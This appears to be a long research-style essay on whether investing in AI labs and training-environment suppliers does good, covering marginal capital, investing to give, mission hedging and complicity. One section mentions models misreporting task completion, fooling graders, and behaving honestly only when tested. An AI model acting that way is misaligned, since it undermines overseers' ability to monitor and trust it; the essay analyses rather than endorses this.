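Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives pretraining more of the credit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes reinforcement learning as a way to draw out abilities that a model already has, and notes that groundbreaking mathematics began to appear once OpenAI upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that the same data suggest almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, and that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3. A fair guess is that reinforcement learning accounted for half of the progress in 2024 and 2025, and its share in 2026 may be lower.

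Bought environments account for only part of that half, since reinforcement learning also takes computing power and good methods. An extra environment adds less than the average one because labs already own thousands. In the example, a dollar spent on tasks counts the same as a dollar spent on research because a lab that budgets well will buy tasks until the last dollar spent on them helps as much as the last dollar spent on anything else.

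That reasoning fails if labs can't buy enough good tasks at the going price. Mercor (2026) calls environments "the defining bottleneck for AI", but it sells them. Mechanize estimates that a lab spends $2,400 on computing per task. If a good task costs $1,000 and replaces a useless one, it saves that $2,400, which would raise the supplier's $60,000 to roughly $144,000. Mechanize is a seller too, and labs throw out many bad tasks before training on them, so the true figure is probably lower.

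Agreements to slow AI down could make reinforcement learning environments more important. Pachocki proposes that labs agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can monitor their models better. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Under such a limit, money invested in companies that sell environments would speed up the one stage of training that labs could still expand freely.

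### What different suppliers sell

Investing in a company that sells coding tasks probably adds the least, since many others can do the same work. Companies that build copies of office software are harder to replace. A lab can't send a thousand copies of a model to practise on Amazon's real checkout page, because Amazon would block them, so somebody has to build an imitation. This work is slow and laborious, and in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh says he thinks this partly explains why models have been slower to learn to use computers than to write code. Models also have more left to learn in office work than in coding. In August, the best of seven leading models averaged 51% on Halluminate's 88 tasks based on real private equity deals.

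*Scientific data* may be the hardest to replace. Medra plans a laboratory with hundreds of robots to produce biological data for AI companies. Kourabi and Patel note that one biological experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. Each dollar therefore buys less data, but few rivals could supply it. In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the venture investor Zhan prefers companies that use physical experiments to grade models, because models can learn to fool graders that people design.

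The kind of ability matters as well as the amount. ChinaTalk warns that biology training environments could help models design bioweapons and that coding environments could help them break into computers. Environments that teach AI research could speed up the development of every later model. A dollar spent on any of these may do more harm than a dollar spent on teaching a model to make slides.

*Human-data companies* work more like staffing agencies: if one fails, its doctors and lawyers can sign up with another. The effect of investment varies more among *computing companies*. A small cloud company may badly need an investor's money to buy chips. But if chips are scarce, another company will buy the ones it can't afford, so the investment will change who owns the chips rather than how many exist.

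### Do "safety" environments differ from ordinary ones?

Some training environments reward a model for admitting failure, staying within its permissions or spotting another model's misconduct. AI safety researchers have argued online about whether selling such environments to labs reduces risk.

Supporters of this training argue that it would make bad intentions easier to detect. Current models often write insecure code or wrongly report that they have finished a task, almost always for innocent reasons, so a model that did the same things on purpose would be hard to spot. If training removed most of the innocent cases, the remaining ones would look suspicious, and a lab could set its monitoring to react to every lie. Supporters are less certain that the training would also make a model with bad intentions safer. They still rate this work below most of the technical research an experienced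 safety researcher could do.

Sceptics expect most of these products to be ordinary training data under a more appealing name. For example, a supplier might claim that an environment in which a model learns to search Wikipedia reduces invented facts, but it would mostly make the model a more useful assistant. Sceptics are more open to environments that train models to monitor other models. They also worry that fewer visible mistakes would make labs look safer than they are and remove warnings that might have led to action. Supporters answer that labs will fix their most embarrassing faults whatever outsiders do.

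The sceptics are probably right about most products, because labs would fund them anyway to satisfy customers. Customers want models that don't invent facts, for example, so labs would fund that training without help from a worried investor. Few customers will pay for a model that reports its own attempts at sabotage. An investor's money could make a real difference to that kind of training, but a company selling it would struggle to earn a return.

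A seller could support its claim by showing that its training reduces lying in unfamiliar situations but barely raises ordinary test scores, though even that result would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's automated misalignment score, where lower is better, falls from 3.19 for its small Haiku 5.5 model to 2.67 for the much larger Fable 5.2. But according to IT之家, Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of when researchers are testing them. A model that scores well on honesty may have learned to be honest only when it is being tested.

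### Is faster progress good?

Some people welcome faster AI progress because it could speed up medical research, and people who are ill now may die before slower progress can help them. They often add that nobody can predict the distant future well enough to justify sacrificing living people for it. Others want more time for safety research. They argue that a delay would postpone the benefits by a few years, but a catastrophe could prevent all later generations from existing. Some also object on principle that no company has the right to risk everyone's lives, whatever the expected gain.

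Others think it matters which lab moves faster. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, and that Anthropic can lead other companies to copy its safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic also pushes those companies to build more powerful AI sooner by competing at the frontier, and that its own safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". Amodei's argument is a weak reason to invest in a supplier that sells the same tasks to several labs, because the supplier helps careless labs as well as careful ones.

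People who agree on every number in the supplier calculation can still reach opposite conclusions about whether the investment does good. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner would save 10 million lives through better medicine but raise the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points. An investor who counts only the 8 billion people alive today expects the added risk to cause 800,000 deaths, far fewer than the 10 million lives saved. An investor who also counts a million years of future civilisation expects to lose 100 of those years to the added risk and gain one from AI arriving sooner. In the example, $1 million in the supplier brings advanced AI forward by 30 seconds, which saves about nine lives by the first investor's count and loses about 50 minutes of civilisation by the second's.

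The two investors would agree if the risk were larger. If speeding up AI by a year raises the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points, the expected deaths exceed 10 million, even counting only people alive today. Suppose the total risk is 5% and an extra year of safety research would cut it by a tenth. Losing that year would then add 0.5 percentage points, four times the threshold, and both investors should want AI to slow down.

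## Can giving the profits to AI safety justify owning shares in a lab?

Someone who wants AI development to slow down may still see a reason to own shares in a lab. If the lab prospers, the profits can fund *AI safety work*, meaning research, policy and other efforts to prevent serious harm from AI. Investing for high returns in order to donate them is called *investing to give*. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because people who feared AI supplied much of its early funding, and at least one person who shared their fear turned down an offer to invest.

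### Anthropic's early investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, became convinced around 2008 that advanced AI could threaten humanity's future. He later helped found the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in AI development. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to AI safety work, invested in the same round.

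Tallinn invested again in 2022, in a $580 million round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also gave money to reduce the dangers of AI. FTX put in $500 million, about 86% of the round, for non-voting shares.

FTX's investment made a profit, but none of it went to AI safety. The exchange collapsed in November 2022, and its administrators sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). Some safety groups lost money they had already received, because the collapse led to clawbacks of grants from FTX's charitable Future Fund, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*

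Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. The page estimates that he originally invested $20–50 million. Its estimates of his whole stake range from 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, so outsiders don't know how much more he could give.

Tallinn invested about $60 million in total. Forbes, as cited by CzechCrunch, estimated that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, or 260 times what he paid. Other estimates differ by billions of euros, according to Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026).

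Anthropic's valuation rose much further than that, about 2,400-fold from the first round to the public offering. Part of the gap arises because Tallinn invested some of his money later, at a higher price. The rest comes from *dilution*, which means that existing holders own a smaller part of a company each time it issues new shares. Suppose an investor pays $10 million for 1% of a company worth $1 billion, and the company then holds five funding rounds, with the new shares in each making up 10% of the total afterwards. The investor ends up with 0.59%. If the company is then worth $350 billion, its valuation has grown 350-fold, but the investor's stake has grown 207-fold.

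### Tallinn's reasons for investing

Tallinn describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and has given three reasons for it in online discussions.

He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that without him, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. In his view, the founders chose investors who cared about safety because they didn't want a venture capitalist's interest in profit to shape their early strategy.

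Tallinn's argument is believable for the $124 million round. It is less convincing for the 2022 round, which took place before ChatGPT had shown how much money a chatbot could make. FTX supplied 86% of that round, and the company might have struggled to replace such a large buyer. Tallinn's own part was far smaller, so his argument may justify his investment but not FTX's.

His second reason is that he gives more when he is richer. Grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his philanthropy goes through other channels. If a venture capitalist had bought his Anthropic shares instead, the lab might have had the same money, and AI safety groups could expect less money from future donations.

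The third reason is that his donations are needed more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well. This is an argument for *mission hedging*, and it can favour AI shares even when they are no more profitable than other investments.

Tallinn is uneasy about his decision to invest. According to CzechCrunch, he told The Wall Street Journal that it was great to have a company so focused on safety, but that funding it was also "proliferation". Before investing, he hesitated because he worried that his money would signal approval, and he discussed the decision with critics of the labs. Looking back, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also accepts that an investor should consider what would happen if everyone who reasons the same way invested.

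### Why Wei Dai refused

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose "b-money" proposal was a forerunner of Bitcoin, was invited to invest during the same early period. He remembers the valuation as about $1 billion, somewhat above the reported figure. He described his decision in the discussion of Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), which proposes that governments and people around the world buy shares in AI companies.

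Dai didn't want to add to the risk of human extinction, and he was concerned mainly about the effect of lending his name to Anthropic. The company had invited several people known for worrying about AI, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He didn't want to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He had formed his view of Amodei's thinking from a private document, *The Big Blob of Compute*, and felt unable to discuss it publicly until years later.

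Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted people like him to hold it to account. But they would have invested through a special purpose vehicle, whose manager held the votes and was not known for worrying about AI. Dai accepted that this arrangement is common among startups, but pointed out that a company can let the vehicle's members direct their own votes, which Anthropic hadn't offered.

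He also feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

In the same discussion, Dai objected that Bostrom's plan would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, Bostrom replied that it might be wrong to punish people financially, after the fact, for following the existing system's incentives, and that praise and blame were better tools. Dai's objection is weaker against investors who actually give their profits away, since they keep little of the reward.

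### Can an investor buy shares and criticise the lab?

One commenter told Dai that he could have invested and then said publicly that his investment was not an endorsement. The commenter argued that Dai's money would have been trivial compared with everyone else's, that most other investors would have ignored his decision, and that the founders would have become just as rich either way. The commenter also worried that demanding more than this would lead people to compete over moral purity.

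Another commenter disagreed. One of their four arguments was that early investment has more effect than later investment, because few investors have come forward yet. The estimates given earlier for private rounds support this.

The commenter also argued that many of Anthropic's early staff joined because people concerned about safety seemed to approve of the company, and that much of its value rests on those staff. One researcher who joined in 2021 has written that he saw the job as an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. This shows that concern about safety attracted at least one employee, but not that he cared who the investors were. Tallinn finds it plausible that sympathetic investors helped with early hiring, though he isn't sure. If they did, the amount they invested understates their effect on the company, and a famous investor who puts in $100,000 may contribute more than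 an unknown one who puts in $1 million.

According to the same commenter, a startup will at least exclude an investor who criticises it from later funding rounds, and usually makes clear without saying so that investors should keep quiet. Tallinn's example doesn't settle whether this is true, because the institute he co-founded called for a pause in 2023, after his last reported investment in Anthropic in 2022. The argument no longer applies to Anthropic, because anyone can now buy its shares on Nasdaq without the company's consent, but it still applies to OpenAI and to new labs.

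The last argument was that owning shares biases the investor. An investor in a leading lab loses money by criticising it or by supporting a law that would reduce its value, and also faces social pressure to take its side. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would have cost Tallinn about $1.6 billion at the offer price. Planning to give the money away doesn't remove the bias and may make it harder to notice, because a donor can tell himself that a lower share price would hurt the charities. Rules against conflicts of interest may help, but they work better when someone other than the investor enforces them.

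The commenter thought at least one investor in Anthropic had plausibly made the right choice, but that most had done nothing about these problems and had simply caused harm.

### How much harm would cancel out the donations?

A *break-even test* compares the extra donations that an investment makes possible with the harm done by the extra money the lab receives. For each dollar invested, investing to give does more good than harm if:

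donated share × (return − ordinary return) × good per granted dollar > additional capital × harm per dollar

"Return" is what the investor gets back for each dollar invested, and "ordinary return" is what the same dollar would have earned elsewhere. The test subtracts the ordinary return because the investor could have donated that much anyway.

Suppose $1 million invested in a lab grows to $10 million, while other investments would have grown to $1.5 million. If the investor donates 80%, AI safety groups receive an extra $6.8 million (80% of the $8.5 million difference). If 10% of the investment is money the lab would not otherwise have raised, the lab gains $100,000. The safety groups gain 68 times as much, so the investment is justified if a dollar of lab funding does less than 68 times as much harm as a granted dollar does good.

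| Case, with an ordinary return of 1.5 | Share donated | Lab return | Additional capital | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 80% | 10 | 10% | 68 |
| The lab is struggling to fill the round | 80% | 10 | 50% | 14 |
| The lab does only fairly well | 80% | 3 | 10% | 12 |
| The investor keeps most of the profit | 10% | 10 | 10% | 8.5 |
| A popular late round | 80% | 2 | 5% | 8 |
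| Tallinn's return, half of it additional | 80% | 260 | 50% | 414 |

The last row overstates the case for early investors, because nobody in 2021 could count on a 260-fold gain. An investor who saw a 5% chance of that gain and a 95% chance of losing everything had an expected return of 13 times the stake. That lowers the break-even ratio from 414 to about 18 when half the money is additional.

Taxes affect how much a donor can give. An American who sells $10 million of shares that cost $1 million might owe about $2.1 million in federal tax. A donor who gives the shares directly to a charity avoids tax on the gain and can also deduct the shares' full market value from other income, as UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* explains. Members of Congress have objected to this double benefit, so it may not last.

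Nobody has measured the ratio of harm to good, but the sizes of the two fields give a starting point. OpenAI and Anthropic were together on course to spend about $31 billion on research computing in 2026. Suppose donors spend $300 million a year on AI safety. In percentage terms, an extra dollar would then add about 100 times as much to safety work as to the labs' research. If 1% more safety funding does as much good as 1% more lab research does harm, a dollar of lab funding does about one-hundredth as much harm as a dollar granted to safety work does good, and every row in the table passes easily.

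That comparison works for someone who adds a little to an established lab. It can badly understate the effect of helping a lab start, because a new competitor may push all the others to move faster. Critics of Tallinn and Moskovitz have argued that Anthropic might have lost much of its early support if people worried about AI had refused to back it. Suppose their refusal would have had a 10% chance of preventing Anthropic from starting, and that Anthropic's existence brought advanced AI forward by a month. Their investment then reduced the time to prepare for advanced AI by about three days on average. Donating 80% of Tallinn's stake would provide $12.5 billion at the offer price, enough to pay for about 40 years of safety work at $300 million a year. Few people who believe in that work would refuse the exchange if the grants did good and the money arrived in time.

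### What if the grants do harm?

Dai doesn't regret missing the investment, largely because he doubts that he could have spent the profits well. He finds it hard to identify people he can trust not to make things worse. He has often regretted directing resources to others, and he thinks the overall effect may have been negative. For example, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was trying to build a safe superintelligence, he thought it should be campaigning for a pause. Now that it does campaign for one, he thinks it is too confident that AI will be misaligned and pays too little attention to other dangers. He fears that if alignment turned out to be easy, there could be a backlash while those other dangers remained.

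If 60% of granted dollars do one unit of good each and the other 40% do one unit of harm, the average granted dollar does 0.2 units of good, and the break-even ratio in the main example falls from 68 to 13.6. If the split is even, the ratio is zero, and no return is high enough to justify the investment. If more dollars do harm than good, a successful investor does more damage than an unsuccessful one. Dai and Tallinn could therefore agree about Anthropic's prospects and about replaceability and still reach opposite decisions.

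Past grants give some support to Dai's caution. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, donated $30 million to OpenAI over three years from 2017, according to Newsio. OpenAI was a nonprofit research group then, but is now one of the companies whose speed worries AI safety donors. A writer quoted in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* thinks people and ideas from the AI safety movement played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so probably affected how soon advanced AI would arrive.

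Tallinn agrees that it is often hard to tell whether a project helps or harms, and says the question comes up repeatedly when his fund's advisers debate grants. But donors don't have to spend money on an average project. They can reject doubtful proposals, fund several groups that disagree, or keep the money until a better project appears. An investor who expects to find even a few clearly useful projects has more reason to invest than Dai does, though only up to the amount those projects can use.

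That limit may matter more as other people's AI shares pay off. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. It also cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Much of that will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. If a tenth went to AI safety, the field's funding would grow from an assumed $300 million a year to $4 billion. Each additional dollar would then be a 13 times smaller share of the total, and the best projects would probably already have funding.

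A granted dollar therefore probably does less good now than it did in 2021. With the larger field, the harm from a dollar of lab funding is about 0.13 times the good from a granted dollar, instead of 0.01 times. If grants do good on average, the rows in the table still pass, but by a smaller margin.

### Shares that pay most when AI moves fast

The break-even test assumes that a donated dollar is equally useful whatever happens to AI. Mission hedging drops that assumption. The donor holds assets that pay most in the futures where their cause needs money most.

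The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), a paper about foundations that own shares in companies whose activities they oppose. In her example, an environmental foundation owns shares in oil companies. If those companies prosper when pollution is worst, the foundation has more to spend when there is more damage to fight. She finds that under those conditions the foundation should own more shares in the companies than an ordinary investor would. Hauke Hillebrandt (2018) extended the approach to other causes, including the risks of AI.

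In a simple example, AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Each dollar of AI shares becomes $3 if AI advances quickly and $0.50 if it advances slowly. A dollar in a neutral investment becomes $1.75 either way, so both investments have the same average return. But a grant of a given size does three times as much good if AI advances quickly, because there is more danger and less time.

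| | Fast future | Slow future | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $3 × 3 = 9 | $0.50 × 1 = 0.5 | 4.75 |
| Neutral investment | $1.75 × 3 = 5.25 | $1.75 × 1 = 1.75 | 3.5 |

The AI shares do 36% more good than the neutral investment, although both earn the same on average. If grants were equally useful in both futures, the two investments would do equal good. If grants instead did three times as much good in the slow future, the AI shares would be worth 2.25 and the neutral investment would still be worth 3.5.

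So a donor has to decide when grants help most. Tallinn thinks they help most when AI moves fast, and there would certainly be more to worry about then. But research takes years, and a slow future leaves time for a grant to train a scientist whose work influences how labs build their models. Many other donors also own AI shares. If AI moves fast and they all become rich, money will be less scarce, and one more dollar may do much less than three times as much good.

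The shares must also rise when AI advances. Michael Dickens, who has modelled mission hedging for charitable investors, points out that such a donor wants to hedge the quantity of a harmful activity, while share prices depend on profits. An oil company can earn more when oil is scarce and expensive, even though people burn less of it. An AI lab can likewise lose value while AI models improve quickly.

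A lab's share price can fall without any sign that AI has become less dangerous. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's shares ended their fourth day of trading at $81.91, after touching $75.61, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. That was 27% below the first trade. Investors were worried about high valuations, the cost of data centres and rising interest rates, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

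A few bad days are weak evidence of how the shares would behave over a decade, and some of the same worries are consistent with the hedge. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times warned that building data centres more slowly would slow Anthropic's development and lower its future revenue. The shares would then fall as AI progress slowed, as the donor had planned. But the newspaper also lists competition from cheaper *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, as a threat to Anthropic's prices. If such models improved quickly, AI could become more dangerous while Anthropic's shares fell.

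A weaker connection removes most of the advantage. Suppose AI shares return $2 on average in the fast future and $1.50 in the slow one, which keeps the overall average at $1.75. Their expected value to the donor falls from 4.75 to 3.75, only 7% above the neutral investment. A donor might reasonably decide that an extra 7% doesn't justify the risk of holding a single industry or company.

### Can donors get the money out in time?

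Even a perfect hedge fails if the donor can't sell the shares. Tallinn has called illiquidity, the difficulty of turning shares into cash, a big constraint on his giving. He concedes that investing in startups and donating the proceeds "does not work too well" if advanced AI arrives very soon.

CzechCrunch reports that he still can't sell his Anthropic shares, more than five years after he first invested, because a lock-up bars earlier shareholders from selling for several months after the listing. Forbes estimates that he owns about 188 million shares. They were worth about $21 billion when trading opened and $15.4 billion at the close on November 24, so he lost more than $5 billion on paper before he could donate any of the money.

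The restrictions vary by shareholder. Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of shares to the offering's underwriters the day after the debut, according to The Straits Times. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL.

In the two-future example, delay matters only in the fast future, where time is short. AI shares are worth 4.75 if the donor can spend all the fast-future gains in time, but 2.5 if the donor can spend only half. The neutral investment is worth 3.5, assuming that the donor can always sell it quickly. The AI shares are worth more only if the donor can spend more than about 72% of the fast-future gains in time.

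After an investor sells the shares, turning the profits into safety work still takes time. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told KSL that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A safety group that receives $10 million has to find researchers, and the researchers need time to produce something a lab will use. A startup stake that may take five years to sell is of little use for funding safety work if the investor expects advanced AI within two years.

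Donors can reduce the delay by giving from their other savings now and replacing the money once they can sell their shares. Tallinn's grants grew while most of his Anthropic wealth existed only on paper, partly because he also held cryptocurrency. Moskovitz and Tuna put part of their stake into a nonprofit vehicle a year before the listing. That committed the money to charity earlier, though the vehicle still had to find a buyer for the shares or wait. An employee whose savings are almost entirely in locked-up shares has neither option.

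### Do listed shares hedge as well?

Publicly traded shares avoid most of the delay, and shares in Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia all offer some exposure to the leading labs. A commenter on Bostrom's proposal suggested that governments buy only from existing shareholders, so that the purchases wouldn't give the companies more capital.

Buying their shares still does a little harm, though. On the cautious estimate given earlier, holding $1 million of listed AI shares lets the companies raise about $6,000 more a year from new shares, or $60,000 over ten years. Putting $1 million into a private round that is struggling to attract investors would add perhaps $500,000 at once.

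The donor gives up the chance of an early investor's enormous gain. If the market has priced the shares sensibly, they should return no more than other investments of similar risk. The break-even test counts only extra returns, so it would give no reason to buy the shares, and their value as a hedge would be the only reason left.

In the two-future example, the hedge adds 1.25 units of good per dollar, where one unit is the good a granted dollar does in the slow future. On a $1 million investment with 80% donated, that equals the good done by $1 million of grants in the slow future. Dividing this by $60,000 of additional capital gives a break-even ratio of about 17. With the weaker hedge, the ratio is 3.3. If share prices respond as strongly to demand as Gabaix and Koijen's work suggests, the companies gain $20,000 to $100,000 a year, and the weaker hedge's ratio falls to between 1 and 0.2.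 Even 0.2 is above the 0.13 estimated for a crowded AI safety field, but the margin is too small to rely on because every number is a guess.

Listed companies differ as hedges against rapid AI progress. Nvidia sells chips to many developers, so it could prosper even if Anthropic's rivals or open-weight models made the fastest progress. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are less sensitive to AI because they earn so much from other businesses, which makes them weaker hedges but steadier investments. Anthropic's own shares depend more on the success of one lab, and would do badly if another lab pulled ahead. A donor who mainly wants money when AI in general speeds up would do better with several listed companies than with a large stake in one lab. The donor could also sell listed shares within days, while an early investor in a private lab might have to wait years.

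## Can an investment be wrong even if it changes nothing?

One person in the LessWrong thread *Ethical AI investments?* sold shares in four technology companies without expecting the sale to slow AI down. The reason was simply "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity". Another commenter thought that holding the shares had almost no effect on the companies, but agreed that choosing to profit from actions that might destroy humanity seems wrong in a way missed by *consequentialism*, the view that only the results of an act can make it right or wrong.

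### The no-difference argument

A consequentialist can argue that if the lab would have done exactly the same without the investment, the investment harmed nobody and so wasn't wrong. But the same argument would excuse people who cause serious harm together. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines thousands of factories whose smoke makes people ill, although nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any single factory, and one molecule more or less seems harmless. Every owner could argue that their own factory harmed nobody.

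Kagan thinks the defence often fails because it ignores small chances of large effects. In one of his examples, a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but one in 25 causes the farm to raise and kill another 25 birds. A customer who doesn't know whether theirs is the 25th purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected harm is one death, the same as if the butcher ordered each bird separately. In general, if n people act and one of them triggers a total harm of B, the expected harm of each act is B ÷ n.

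Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, denies that the chance is usually 1 in n. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 5,000 more only if sales passed 18,000. Someone who knows this and buys one shirt has far less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing Richard to print more, so the expected effect is close to zero extra shirts rather than one. Budolfson argues that real supply chains for meat and electricity also have reliable *buffers*, spare stock or slack that absorbs one person's choice.

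Buying shares resembles both cases. Anthropic's public offering had a buffer like Richard's, because investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as the company was selling. Without about six-sevenths of those orders, the company would still have sold every share. But the price would have fallen long before that point, so the company would have received less per share. Anthropic's cash, about $237 billion after the offering, is a second buffer, between what it raises and what it spends. A new lab that can't fill its first round has neither buffer. An investor there is like a customer in another version of Kagan's shop, where a yellow light shows that the next purchase will trigger an order.

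An investment said to "change nothing" usually has a very small effect, which can still matter if enough is at stake. In the earlier worked example, investing $1 million in a popular lab round brought advanced AI forward by about six seconds. If bringing it forward by a year adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of human extinction, six seconds adds about eight expected deaths among people alive today. An investor who believed those numbers would see a problem even without a theory of complicity, though they would also have to count the good that the profits could do. But the example assumes that the lab spends the money, which Anthropic may not need to do for years.

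The philosopher Julia Nefsky distrusts calculations of this kind. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Richard Chappell quotes her point that they involve either an extremely small chance of making a difference or a chance of making only a tiny difference. Chappell defends the calculations, and replies separately to Budolfson in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020). He thinks the strongest reasons for one person not to bother are equally reasons for the whole group not to bother, so he asks how many people would have to act together to get through the buffer. For listed AI shares, investors with about 45% of all wealth would have to refuse them to raise the companies' cost of capital by one percentage point, but for a new lab's first funding round, a dozen people might be enough.

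### Taking part in a wrong

Suppose another buyer would supply every dollar an investor withheld. Torpman (2024) argues in *Responsibility-Based Reasons to Act in Collective Impact Cases* that a person can have a reason to avoid contributing causally to a harm even if they can't change the outcome. Someone who bought new shares in Anthropic's offering contributes in this sense if the company spends their money on chips, even though another investor's money would have bought the same chips. Someone who bought shares on the exchange the next morning doesn't, because their money went to the previous owner, not the company.

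Christopher Kutz goes further in *Complicity* (2000). Hundreds of Allied bombers attacked Dresden in February 1945, and each crew could say that the city would have burned even without them. Kutz thinks they were all accountable for the result, because each intended to do their part in the joint attack. On this view, people are complicit in a wrong that others commit, meaning they share moral responsibility for it, because they joined in, whatever difference they made.

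A lab's engineers clearly take part in its work. It is less clear that a shareholder does, since someone who buys shares because they look cheap isn't trying to build anything. Sandbu (2012), in *Stakeholder Duties*, tries to show how a shareholder might take part, using the example of a burglar who sells certificates promising a share of his loot. Suppose you buy one for a cent from an earlier holder and plan to resell it. You haven't enabled any burglary, and you may never receive any loot. Financially, you are in much the same position as a shareholder in a burglar-alarm company. Yet buying the certificate still seems wrong, which Sandbu explains by saying that the burglar is now working partly for you.

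Sandbu thinks the same is true of companies. Their founders authorise a board to act for them without knowing what it will decide, much as a husband who lets his wife plan the holiday commits himself to going wherever she chooses. Anyone who later buys a share takes over the founders' position. Bondholders only have a contract with the company, so he assigns them less responsibility. He accepts that ignorance and lack of power can excuse a shareholder.

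Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, uses a similar argument to reach the stricter conclusion that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that persistently behaves badly unless you are able and willing to stop it. Telling the board that you don't authorise the bad behaviour doesn't make buying the shares acceptable, because the board acts for all shareholders as long as they own shares. Langtry applies this to funds as well. A single bad holding may be an oversight, but if a fund's managers can foresee that their method of choosing shares will include a significant number of badly behaved companies, they buy those shares on behalf of everyone in the fund. He makes an exception for some employees whose jobs require them to join a particular pension scheme, but thinks they may have a duty to lobby it.

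These arguments apply less well to Anthropic. Sandbu and Langtry both rely on the idea that a board gets its authority from the shareholders, but Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, and the shares it sold to FTX and the chip companies carried no votes. A shareholder without a vote looks more like one of Sandbu's bondholders. Langtry could answer that a powerless shareholder has even more reason not to buy, but his explanation of why the board acts for that shareholder would still be weaker.

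Kutz himself raised another doubt about Sandbu's argument. He suggested that climate harm is usually an unwanted side effect of legitimate business, so it makes more sense to ask whether investors should help pay for a change of course than whether they are to blame. An AI catastrophe would also be an unwanted side effect. Sandbu replied that an investor still has to decide whether to own the shares. That is true, but Kutz's point makes comparisons with burglars and bombers less persuasive.

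### How much complicity?

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). One of their main cases is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide. Lepora and Goodin assess complicity using four factors. The table applies these factors to two investors, assuming that the lab's work is wrong.

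| Factor | Early investor in a lab | Buyer of a few listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the main wrong is | The same for both | The same for both |
| Responsibility: whether the person acted freely, knew they were contributing and knew it was wrong | High if they understood the dangers | High for an AI researcher, low for someone who has never thought about AI |
| Contribution: how essential, how close to the wrong and how hard to undo it was, and whether the person helped plan the wrong | Possibly essential and hard to undo | Almost certainly inessential |
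| Shared purpose: whether the person wants what the wrongdoer wants | Varies | Usually wants only a higher share price |

Lepora and Goodin roughly multiply the first three factors and add a term for shared purpose. So a person who contributed almost nothing deserves little blame, unless they wanted the wrong to succeed. Complicity can also be the right choice. An aid agency that leaves a camp avoids complicity, but the refugees go hungry. An investor who gives the profits to AI safety work could defend owning the shares in the same way.

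### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic moral theologians have long studied when a person may contribute to someone else's wrongdoing. Argandoña (2014), in *Why should we invest responsibly*, recalls that the ethics manuals of his youth discussed a person's responsibility for cooperating in what others do. The tradition distinguishes *formal cooperation*, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim, from *material cooperation*, in which the helper contributes without sharing it. In this tradition, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation can be acceptable if the helper has a good enough reason and doesn't carry out part of the wrongful act. The reason must be stronger when the help is *proximate*, or closely connected to the wrong, than when it is *remote*.

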